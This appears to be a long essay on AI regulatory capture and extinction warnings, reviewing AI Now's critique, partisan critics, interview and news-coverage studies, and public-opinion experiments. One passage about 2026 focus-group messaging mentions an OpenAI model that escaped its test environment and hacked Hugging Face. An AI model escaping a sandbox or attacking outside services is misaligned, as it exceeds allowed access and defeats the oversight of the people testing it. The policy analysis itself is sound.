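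### Who decides how safe is safe enough

AI Now's most original contribution concerns who has authority over risk. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have adopted the terms of safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning. The paper begins with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished the scientific part of risk analysis from the political part. Experts estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would hurt. Society, through its elected representatives and regulators, decides how much of that risk to tolerate, and so sets the threshold above which somebody must act.

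Engineers then design to the threshold, which someone else has already chosen and which is often a number. On one common scale, a safety system at the lowest level may fail up to one in ten times it is needed, and a system at the highest level no more than one in 10,000 times. To show that a design meets its threshold, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

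Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies have reversed this order. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, when the case should show that the system meets a target society has already set. In other frameworks, companies promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining catastrophe. A company can therefore choose its own goal, describe it in terms that nobody can measure, and announce that it has succeeded. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". For a similar reason, they object to how AI companies use the term "red-teaming". In cybersecurity it means a staged attack to test whether an organization can detect and resist intruders, but AI companies use it for prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful.

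The practical worry is that officials who hear familiar terms will assume the usual standards apply. The AI Now Institute's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* quotes contracts under which the American military has already paid AI companies for "risk forecasting" about their own future products. Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the companies' supposed skill at such forecasts dubious. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, she objected to putting "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability". In November 2026, when WIRED asked ten experts about AI's real dangers, she again pointed to the rigorous methods of the existing field of risk assessment.

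One difficulty is that those methods depend on a system having a defined use. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and Khlaaf and Myers West note that no test exists for vehicles in general. They conclude that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in the abstract. Defenders of the newer methods can accept this and still ask who should examine a model that millions of people will put to uses nobody listed, or an agent that leaves the setting for which engineers assessed it. Tests of what a model can do are an attempt to answer that question. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that such tests can be constructive if people apply systematic safety thinking to them.

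Starr is also an awkward example of keeping experts separate from the people who decide. Starr came from the nuclear industry and did more than supply estimates. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. Regulators were free to reject this threshold, which is the difference that matters to Khlaaf and Myers West.

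Starr's figure also makes it harder to confine the objection to present harms. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about a 1% risk of death per person per year, or roughly 10,000 deaths a year per million people, about a hundred times Starr's upper limit. AI Now considers such estimates unsubstantiated, and no safety engineer would accept one as a calculation. But anyone who believes the estimate has more reason than AI Now does to take the decision away from the companies. People who fear extinction can therefore accept the whole complaint about the companies' authority to decide, and the pause letter made part of that complaint in its line about unelected tech leaders.

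### Critics who need less of the argument

Timnit Gebru's version of the argument leaves out most of these steps. She thinks the companies want to police themselves to escape liability under existing laws. Courts could apply those laws without taking a position on extinction. Relying on existing laws, like Dickinson's preference for courts and general laws, gives companies no new rule to shape but would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

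Yew and Judge include privacy tools and bias controls, as well as alignment techniques, among the technical fixes that companies can offer in place of law. If they are right, talk of present harms can serve a company in the same way as talk of extinction, because it can announce that its software has fixed discrimination as easily as it can announce progress on alignment. In that case, moving the debate from future risks to present ones would not be enough to protect it from industry influence.

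AI Now's own statements in 2026 often rely on this simpler suspicion of self-interest, which does not depend on any view about extinction. When OpenAI's head of global affairs published an essay on policy that autumn, Kate Brennan dismissed it as the work of a company advocating policies "for its own benefit". A proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate conference let signatories choose their own steps, and Alli Finn said of it, "We can't trust them to grade their own homework", according to the AI Now Institute.

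### The same charge from the right

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies instead of two opposing sides. Some of them agree about the charge that the companies act out of self-interest but disagree about nearly everything else.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the conservative case in a June 2023 essay that used Yandle's terms and cast AI executives as the bootleggers. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who like Andreessen wanted fewer rules, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

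Conservative columnists took up the theme in the autumn of 2026. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, argued that AI companies benefit from alarm. When the companies requested an antitrust exemption, Erickson told them, in a column on the conservative website The Patriot Post, to stop pretending that they needed one "so you can form a cartel". Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, offered a financial motive, arguing that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in what is effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Carney called the result "regulatory robbery".

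AI Now and these writers agree that the warnings help the people who give them. That alone does not favor any particular policy, and they disagree about what governments should do. The conservative critics fear entry-barrier capture and want governments to hold back, whereas AI Now fears corrosive capture and wants them to act. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a position between them, arguing that the Trump administration is foolish to think regulation unnecessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

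The right is divided. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) describes the Trump coalition as a "shotgun marriage" between social conservatives, who value order and the family, and technology libertarians, who want innovation without permission. The two groups split in 2025 over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would also have nullified existing state laws. Social conservatives can distrust AI companies as much as Coulter does and still want the states to restrain them.

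The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm stands to gain from lighter rules, and Sacks spoke for an administration that opposed state regulation. If a speaker's interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit theirs along with Amodei's.

### An old fear with new backers

Philip Ball, a British science writer, goes further than most critics. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the extinction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. This is wrong about where the idea came from. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a skeptical review of recent predictions of doom, traces the reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, both before OpenAI was founded in December 2015. The reasoning is that a machine able to improve its own design would soon far surpass human intelligence,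 and if its goals conflicted with ours it could kill us.

Ball's claim is more defensible if it is that the industry made an existing fear more prominent. Kayser-Bril's documents suggest that governments paid little attention to this fear before 2023, and they paid attention soon after company leaders endorsed it.

Many people who fear AI's dangers do not run AI companies. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that 20 people who study or promote AI safety, including Hinton, Bengio and former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, remained deeply committed when interviewed as political interest in AI risk was fading. People who had adopted the warning only as a tactic would have had good reason to drop it by then. When Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he insisted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone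 and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt."

This evidence counts strongly against Seymour's claim of a public relations game. It counts much less against AI Now's argument, which is about effects, because a person can be entirely sincere and still give the companies free publicity. AI Now contends in its AGI chapter that those most vocal about existential risk have done "as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone, and cites an interview with Hinton.

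A speaker's motive also doesn't decide whether a warning is true. Cigarette executives had a strong motive to deny that smoking caused cancer, but medical research, not their motive, proved them wrong. Motive matters most when listeners can't check a claim and have to decide how far to trust the speaker, as is often the case with AI. Axios points out that the large laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead, so their warnings may concern progress that outsiders cannot yet observe. Outsiders would also be unable to detect an exaggeration. Giving independent researchers early access to the models would reduce the need to guess at motives.

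Some of the companies' harshest critics have concluded that the danger is real. Fight for the Future's *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) asks lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities that AI affects most, and to write strict rules "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players". Phillips wants organized labor and state regulation to confront the danger together. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers of The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction but considers many other catastrophes a clear risk, and asks why ruthless private companies have such power over the future.

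These writers accept AI Now's view of the companies and most of its demands. They reject only the idea that distrust of the companies is a reason to dismiss the danger. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that much of the left dismisses it, treating AI as something to hate, mock and ignore. If the danger is real, dismissing it could also help the companies, because it would leave them and their allies to work out the response.

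### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Starr's distinction between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it also helps to organize this argument. Evidence can show whether AI systems have the abilities that the warnings describe, and whether the warnings have changed public concern, the choice of experts or the law. Either side could turn out to be wrong on any of these points.

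Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Starr observed that people do not simply add up harms. Many would consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Simple addition is also disputed in the case of extinction, where a 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any harm that AI does today. Better evidence about AI might persuade critics who reject the 1% figure, but no experiment will refute those who object to putting a speculative calculation ahead of injuries to people who can already be named.

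Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the debate as partly a contest over power and the distribution of resources. That contest includes the question of how much a company may profit from a rule that also protects the public. It also includes AI Now's objection to companies choosing their own safety thresholds, which would hold even if all the companies' forecasts proved correct.

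## What policy experts report and what news coverage shows

The charge includes two factual claims, that AI companies influence policy and that they do so by talking about danger. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI policy, and who see some of this influence firsthand, about how it works. Another team searched 100 news articles for signs of capture and published the results in 2026. Both teams found a great deal of influence, but neither listed warnings of extinction among the ways companies exert it.

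### Seventeen interviews

Kevin Wei, the lead author, held 17 interviews online, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The team found interviewees through published lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals, and tried to include a range of ideological backgrounds. It did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. That excluded people with a motive to defend the companies, but it also meant that interviewees described the companies' aims as outsiders.

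Wei first asked interviewees open questions about what AI regulation should achieve and what companies want from it. Wei then showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked whether anything was missing and which entries mattered most for AI. The final list had 15 entries.

| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Stressing some problems over others, or framing them to suit industry | 15 |
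| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers and think tanks that officials listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or sharing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials favor people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Revolving door | People move between government and industry jobs | 3 to 6 |
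| Group identity | Officials favor people they see as their own kind | 3 to 6 |
| Relationship networks | Officials favor people they know | 3 to 6 |
| Private regulator capture | Influencing auditors and bodies that write technical standards | 3 to 6 |
| Public relations | Appealing directly to the public | 3 to 6 |
| Donations and gifts | Paying for campaigns, or giving officials favors | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying officials with lawsuits or stalled committees | 1 |
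| Information overload | Swamping officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | Warning officials of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Fifteen of the 17 interviewees chose agenda-setting, which is good evidence that experts find it important but poor evidence of how common it is. The definition was very broad, covering any attempt to emphasize a perspective, set priorities or frame a problem in industry's favor, which includes most of what a lobbyist says. The interviewees also chose from a prepared list, and Wei invited them to include mechanisms that companies might use in the future as well as those already in use.

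The list did include some things that scholars had mostly overlooked. Wei and colleagues also reviewed 120 articles that touched on industry influence over AI policy, usually in a few sentences. Only one discussed status, which came up in seven of the 17 interviews. Deference to impressive people is central to the critics' claim that warnings turn AI executives into authorities, so it is odd that so few researchers had looked at it.

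### How companies set the agenda

An expert at an American think tank told Wei that "the battle is being fought on the front of agenda-setting". The interviewees described several ways companies try to set the agenda. In the most familiar, companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win the race with China. They also present safety and innovation as a choice between two alternatives, or describe freely available models as a source of growth that regulation would damage. Two interviewees traced this kind of argument to the technology industry's libertarian rhetoric of the 1990s.

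Another method is to choose what people measure. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in their models' text and pictures as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. A company can improve its score on that measure without addressing AI's effects on jobs, inequality or democratic control. The same researcher thought this focus had let police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed, and said that companies "toss up their hands" when asked about them. Diversity in generated pictures is a response to bias, which is a present harm, so the example supports the suspicion that companies can use present harms as well as future ones to steer a debate.

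Companies also give lawmakers a starting point for regulation. The interviewees pointed to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for tightening safeguards as its models become more capable. An executive at an American think tank said that such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation, because lawmakers without a proposal of their own start from the companies' version. This is the closest the interviews come to the critics' charge, since Anthropic both describes catastrophic risk and offers a template for managing it. But Wei and colleagues note that voluntary standards can be beneficial, and a company's template may be better than what a legislature would have written without it.

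The last method is to retreat into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared it to arguing with the military over its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing" because the military has more of them and knows them better. A British policy expert said that a technical discussion shuts out groups that have a stake in the outcome but no engineers.

These methods can reinforce one another when companies repeat the same message. An expert at a technical research organization called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. Trade associations help create that appearance, and their largest member companies may have more say over what they ask for.

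Warnings of extinction are missing from this account, and every narrative that the study reports under agenda-setting is an argument for less regulation. One interviewee did mention workshops at which companies help officials decide which risks are salient, and extinction might have been among them. The researchers knew of the argument that extinction warnings are a distraction, since their preprint cites an Atlantic article titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" as a source on rules that strike a poor balance between safety and justice.

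The interviewees' descriptions of tech executives' status are even harder to reconcile with the charge. According to the expert at the research organization, executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as old and out of date and promoted "the builders", who supposedly understood AI so well that they knew there was no reason to fear it. An employee of a European think tank said that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". These executives were claiming authority by reassuring people, not by frightening them as critics such as Calo expect. Officials may defer to the people building AI regardless of what those people say about its dangers.

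### Fear of weak rules

Most of the interviewees feared corrosive capture, in which industry influence produces weak regulation or none. They worried about exemptions for particular companies, rules that put every duty on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer, and reliance on self-regulation. Some also expected weak enforcement. The foundation's grantmakers recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race for years because the officials responsible did not understand what was happening online. They thought each year of inaction made the lack of protection seem more normal.

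Only three interviews covered whether companies use AI policy to affect competition, and two of those interviewees doubted that it was happening. The think-tank executive said that AI companies were not yet trying to build barriers against competitors because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That argument was about early 2024, and it has weakened as the companies' revenue has grown. An economist at another think tank gave a more durable reason, saying that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This is the training-cost objection to the theory of entry-barrier capture.

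The former congressional staffer, however, gave an explanation very close to Salop and Scheffman's. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because such a law spares them new spending and forces their competitors to match them. Other interviewees thought some companies sincerely want to protect the public, or that a company may support a rule when a competitor's behavior is unpopular. None of the interviewees had access to the companies' own discussions.

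Most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. They had little to judge, because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also warn that an accusation of capture can be premature while the debate is still going on. The finding doesn't cover the laws that American states passed later, but it does mean that most of them did not think the extinction warnings of 2023 had already given the companies control of policy.

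### A hundred news articles

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, approached the question through the news. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss reports about AI regulation and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political contributions
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in AI companies
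- market influence, such as setting technical standards through industry groups
- elusion of law, which includes ignoring laws, misreading them and punishing whistleblowers
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research, hyping technology and playing down harm

The list is broader than Wei's and includes conduct that most people would not call regulatory capture. A company that breaks copyright law eludes the law, but it has not changed the law or persuaded anyone to stop enforcing it. The 249 instances of capture mechanisms that Birhane and colleagues count are reports of conduct that might contribute to capture, not captured policies.

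The 100 articles came from two sources. To check whether their categories worked, the researchers used 25 articles drawn at random from a collection of 100 about capture that they had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from a Google News search of three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also covered the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters stories, narrowed them to 683 by searching the titles for certain words, judged 181 of those relevant, and sampled 75.

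The forum articles contained 79 of the instances and the Reuters articles 170. All 25 forum articles described at least one mechanism, as expected given how the researchers collected them. More surprisingly, 64 of the 75 Reuters articles did too, although the researchers had selected those for their relevance to AI regulation. Articles from early 2025, around the French summit, described about three mechanisms each, compared with two in the earlier periods.

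Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles (ten articles) but only 3% of those from Reuters (two articles). The revolving door appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters articles. People who study capture share articles about lobbyists, while a news agency reports summits, lawsuits and new rules. Any total that combines the two sets therefore depends on how many articles the researchers took from each.

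Two members of the team read each article separately before comparing notes. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 options and several allowed per article, but two trained readers disagreed completely on about a third of the articles, which shows that the mechanisms are not obvious. In one case, a reader treated a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of a government. The other reader did not, and the team narrowed the definition to explicit threats and dropped the label from that article.

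The annotators settled their differences by discussion and left out any mechanism they could not agree on. This removed mistakes and made the labels consistent, but it could not correct for assumptions the whole team shared. A team with a different view of the industry might have reached a different consensus from the same articles.

### Eleven narratives, none of them about extinction

The annotators also wrote down, in their own words, any argument in an article that served to justify capture. They found such arguments in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 recurring narratives. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles. Complaints about red tape were second, at 15%. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race and of falling behind, were third. Arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12%, and complaints that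 rules are unclear or inconsistent appeared in 7%.

Where the study gives separate figures, all of these narratives were more common in the hand-picked articles than in the Reuters sample. Red tape, for example, appeared in 28% of the forum articles and 11% of the Reuters articles. The six rarer narratives were that innovation should come first and regulation later, that regulation limits freedom, that lawmakers don't understand technology, that society needs AI too much to let the law get in its way, that AI will make government efficient, and that the industry can regulate itself.

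None of the 11 narratives is about extinction or AI being dangerous. The national-interest narrative does appeal to fear, but the fear is of a rival country having better AI.

This absence is partly due to the method. The annotators looked for arguments that justify capture, which in practice meant arguments against regulation, but people who warn of extinction are usually calling for some kind of regulation. The search may also have missed relevant stories, because its title keywords included "OpenAI", "summit" and "regulat" but not "Anthropic", "safety", "risk" or "extinction". The list of mechanisms includes playing down harm but not exaggerating it. An annotator who thought an extinction warning was a sales pitch could have filed it under hype or under "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety without doing anything about it.

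Even so, the annotators could write in any narrative they liked, and they were not inclined to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. Their first period included the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments and companies met to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI. If executives had regularly used those dangers to argue for weaker or friendlier rules, some trace of it should have appeared among the 11 narratives.

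The result is evidence against the idea that the industry influences policy mainly by talking about extinction. It fits corrosive capture much better than entry-barrier capture, because nearly all the arguments are for fewer, later or lighter rules. Some of the industry's conservative critics make the same arguments. When David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, he also said that state regulation was hurting startups. An annotator on this project would probably have recorded that claim as a narrative that serves the industry.

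The critics' claim about expertise could still be right, since an executive might gain authority from a warning and then use it to complain about red tape. But the researchers recorded only the second step, the complaints.

A funder on the critics' side gives a similar list of narratives. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* opens with the charge itself, observing that Anthropic's valuation soared while the company warned that its Mythos model could upend whole economies. The fund then names three beliefs that obstruct the groups it supports: that regulation stifles innovation, that AI is inevitable progress, and that AI can solve national security problems. Extinction is not on the list, although an organization that believes the charge would have had every reason to include it. The fund also supports Birhane's laboratory, so its list isn't independent confirmation.

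### Whom journalists quote

If warnings about AI made people at technology companies into authorities, journalists should have quoted them more after 2023 than before. Several studies have counted whom journalists quote about AI, and most found that they often quote people from the industry.

Tanner and Bryden (2023) examined 1,000 articles for the consultancy Rootcause. According to Birhane and colleagues, Tanner and Bryden found that journalists quoted corporate figures far more often than anyone else and that the 25 most-quoted people and organizations included nobody from civil society. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest included academics, officials and campaigners.

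Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". It usually presented people from outside the industry as skeptics, whatever they said. An article on competition with China named industry figures but referred to the people worried about lost jobs and disinformation only as "civil society groups and academics". These descriptions show whom the newspaper treated as experts better than a count of sources could, although they come from one newspaper over three months.

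Industry was prominent in news coverage of AI long before its leaders signed public statements about extinction. In 2018, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported on eight months of articles in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022) reviews earlier research, including a British study and a German study that each found only 4% of articles cited anyone from civil society.

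The 33% for 2018 and the 67% for 2024 don't show that the warnings doubled the industry's share. The 2018 figure covers six British outlets, while the 2024 figure covers a single American newspaper. Between those years, ChatGPT also made a few companies daily news, and a story about a product launch or a lawsuit against OpenAI will quote OpenAI whether or not its chief executive has ever mentioned extinction.

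The results also depend heavily on how researchers count. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied 1,588 articles published in eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers in the two years before ChatGPT. They counted who put forward each interpretation of AI, rather than who was quoted. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business figures 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with software, politicians came first with 32.8% and journalists fell to 14.6%. The software counted names that were the subject of a sentence, so it included politicians whose actions were only being reported and missed the journalists who wrote the articles.

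In the hand-coded results, business figures provided about 36% of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, and scientists provided about 31%. Business led but was far from having a monopoly. Journalists themselves supplied most of the interpretations of AI that readers saw. Some may have repeated what companies told them, but counting speakers would not show this.

Zai and colleagues also recorded which speakers were hopeful and which were fearful. One category covered extreme views of AI, from the key to the future to a creation that might overrule or destroy humanity. Business figures and politicians tended toward the euphoric end, while campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science were more likely to be apocalyptic. Before 2023, then, newspaper readers were more likely to see frightening predictions from people outside the industry than from people inside it. The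 Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* adds that many technologists in the private sector complain about negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots", which suggests that many in the industry do not see alarming stories as free advertising.

### Which dangers make the news

Later studies suggest that the news has also kept covering present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in several countries and found that social, economic and environmental risks were the most common. In the United States, left-leaning outlets gave those risks the most attention, while right-leaning ones concentrated on misuse by malicious people. Extinction warnings did not crowd out present harms, though those harms might have received more coverage without the warnings.

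A gloomy tone in AI coverage is weak evidence that the warnings worked. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American articles about AI were unusually likely to carry a cautionary lesson. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how negative North American news is in general, including articles not mainly about AI.

The critics have somewhat better evidence from online video. Tanner's research for Rootcause also covered 30,000 YouTube videos. According to The Maybe's *Insight Session*, an announcement of a talk on the findings, videos about global or existential risks got extremely high numbers of plays per video, so anyone who wants an audience has a reason to raise the subject. But most of the AI videos did not deal with social, political or moral questions. For these creators, the main alternative to extinction as a topic may have been new products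 rather than discrimination.

The company that warns the most also doesn't necessarily get the most attention. The media-measurement firm Carma studied 12,000 articles published in 2025. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual AI companies and Anthropic 4%, even though Anthropic had presented itself as the cautious one. Anthropic's coverage was not much more favorable than its competitors', either. OpenAI had by far the better-known product, and in 2025 that brought much more publicity than a reputation for caution did. However, this compares two companies that warn, since Altman had also signed the extinction statement, and it predates the alarms of autumn 2026, which put Anthropic in the headlines.

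None of these studies tests the claim about expertise directly, because none compares the sources in articles about extinction with those in articles about other AI topics.

### Influence that never reaches the newspapers

Advocacy came up in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews, while lobbying came up in two of the 75 Reuters articles. The interviewees described private meetings, informational events and "salon dinners", which seldom make news unless something goes wrong. Public records show that AI companies lobby heavily, but a researcher who relied on Reuters would conclude that they hardly lobby.

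Wei and colleagues chose interviews because they can reveal more than newspapers about what companies do in private. They note that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. If that is common, executives' speeches are a poor guide to what their lobbyists ask for, and a study of public warnings could get a company's position entirely wrong. But the interviewees could describe only the meetings they had attended or heard about, and the sample included nobody from a developer, who might have known what the company asked for and why.

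Saying that officials adopted the industry's framing assumes that they got it from companies, which is hard to establish. Birhane and colleagues found that officials who seemed to have adopted this framing most often appeared in articles that also stressed competitiveness. But finance ministers cared about competitiveness long before anyone lobbied them about AI, and a company may simply repeat what a government already wants to hear. To determine whether a company influenced an official, a researcher would need to know what the official thought before meeting the company, or find similar officials who never met it.

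The team says its paper makes no finding about the extent of capture or its causes. In the University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, an author says that "we cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. Yet the announcement's first sentence says that AI companies influence policy with the methods of the tobacco and oil industries. The paper does show that journalists describe similar methods, but the team says it cannot establish whether those methods worked.

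Neither study has an independent measure of the public interest. Wei asked interviewees what AI regulation should achieve, and they named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Some of the goals, such as innovation and rights protection, can conflict. Birhane and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying conduct instead of results. By their definitions, a private meeting with a regulator is a mechanism of capture whether the company asks for a loophole or points out a dangerous mistake in a draft.

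Some companies that complain about red tape want to escape a duty that protects people, while others object to a form that three agencies require and nobody reads. An annotator reading a news article will usually see the same words in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to read the rule and find out what it does.

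## Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Experiments come closer than interviews or news coverage to showing how worried people would be about biased or intrusive AI if nobody had ever warned them of extinction, because researchers can randomly choose who sees a warning. The largest experiments on the question found little sign that such warnings distract the public. But the AI Now Institute's complaint about attention also applies to officials, and there is much less evidence about them.

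### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments. The two University of Zurich political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

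One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

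The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
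| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. Only the first, +0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. It is evidence against distraction, because people in that study who read about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing present harms too.

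The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 can't rule out a drop among Britons. Its estimate is also imprecise. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A large distraction effect among Americans is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

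*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, treated the result as decisive and said the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

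Her wording fits the data better. The control group read no headlines during the experiment, but its members had lived through the warnings of 2023. If those warnings had already lowered concern about present harms, they would have lowered it in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal the drop. The experiments also varied the danger described in the headlines but not who was warning about it, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a warning from a chief executive.

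### When people have to choose

Another limitation of rating scales is that participants don't have to choose between concerns. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare messages about AI for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged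 18 to 24.

The team comes from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and wants to mobilize the public on AI. It takes the danger of extinction seriously but recommends talking about jobs and children, because it expects those subjects to create the demand for regulation that warnings of extinction have not. This is nearly the opposite of the distraction charge. The test measured only which messages people found compelling, and people may not act on a message they find compelling.

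Campaigners can also use the two kinds of harm together. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the case for safety rules that worked with both began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but these participants could apparently worry about a catastrophe and still care about privacy.

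Longer reading may affect people differently from headlines. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views of it, and found little effect. They also gave a separate group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and compared 97 people's answers before and after reading. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much more negative, and lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe.

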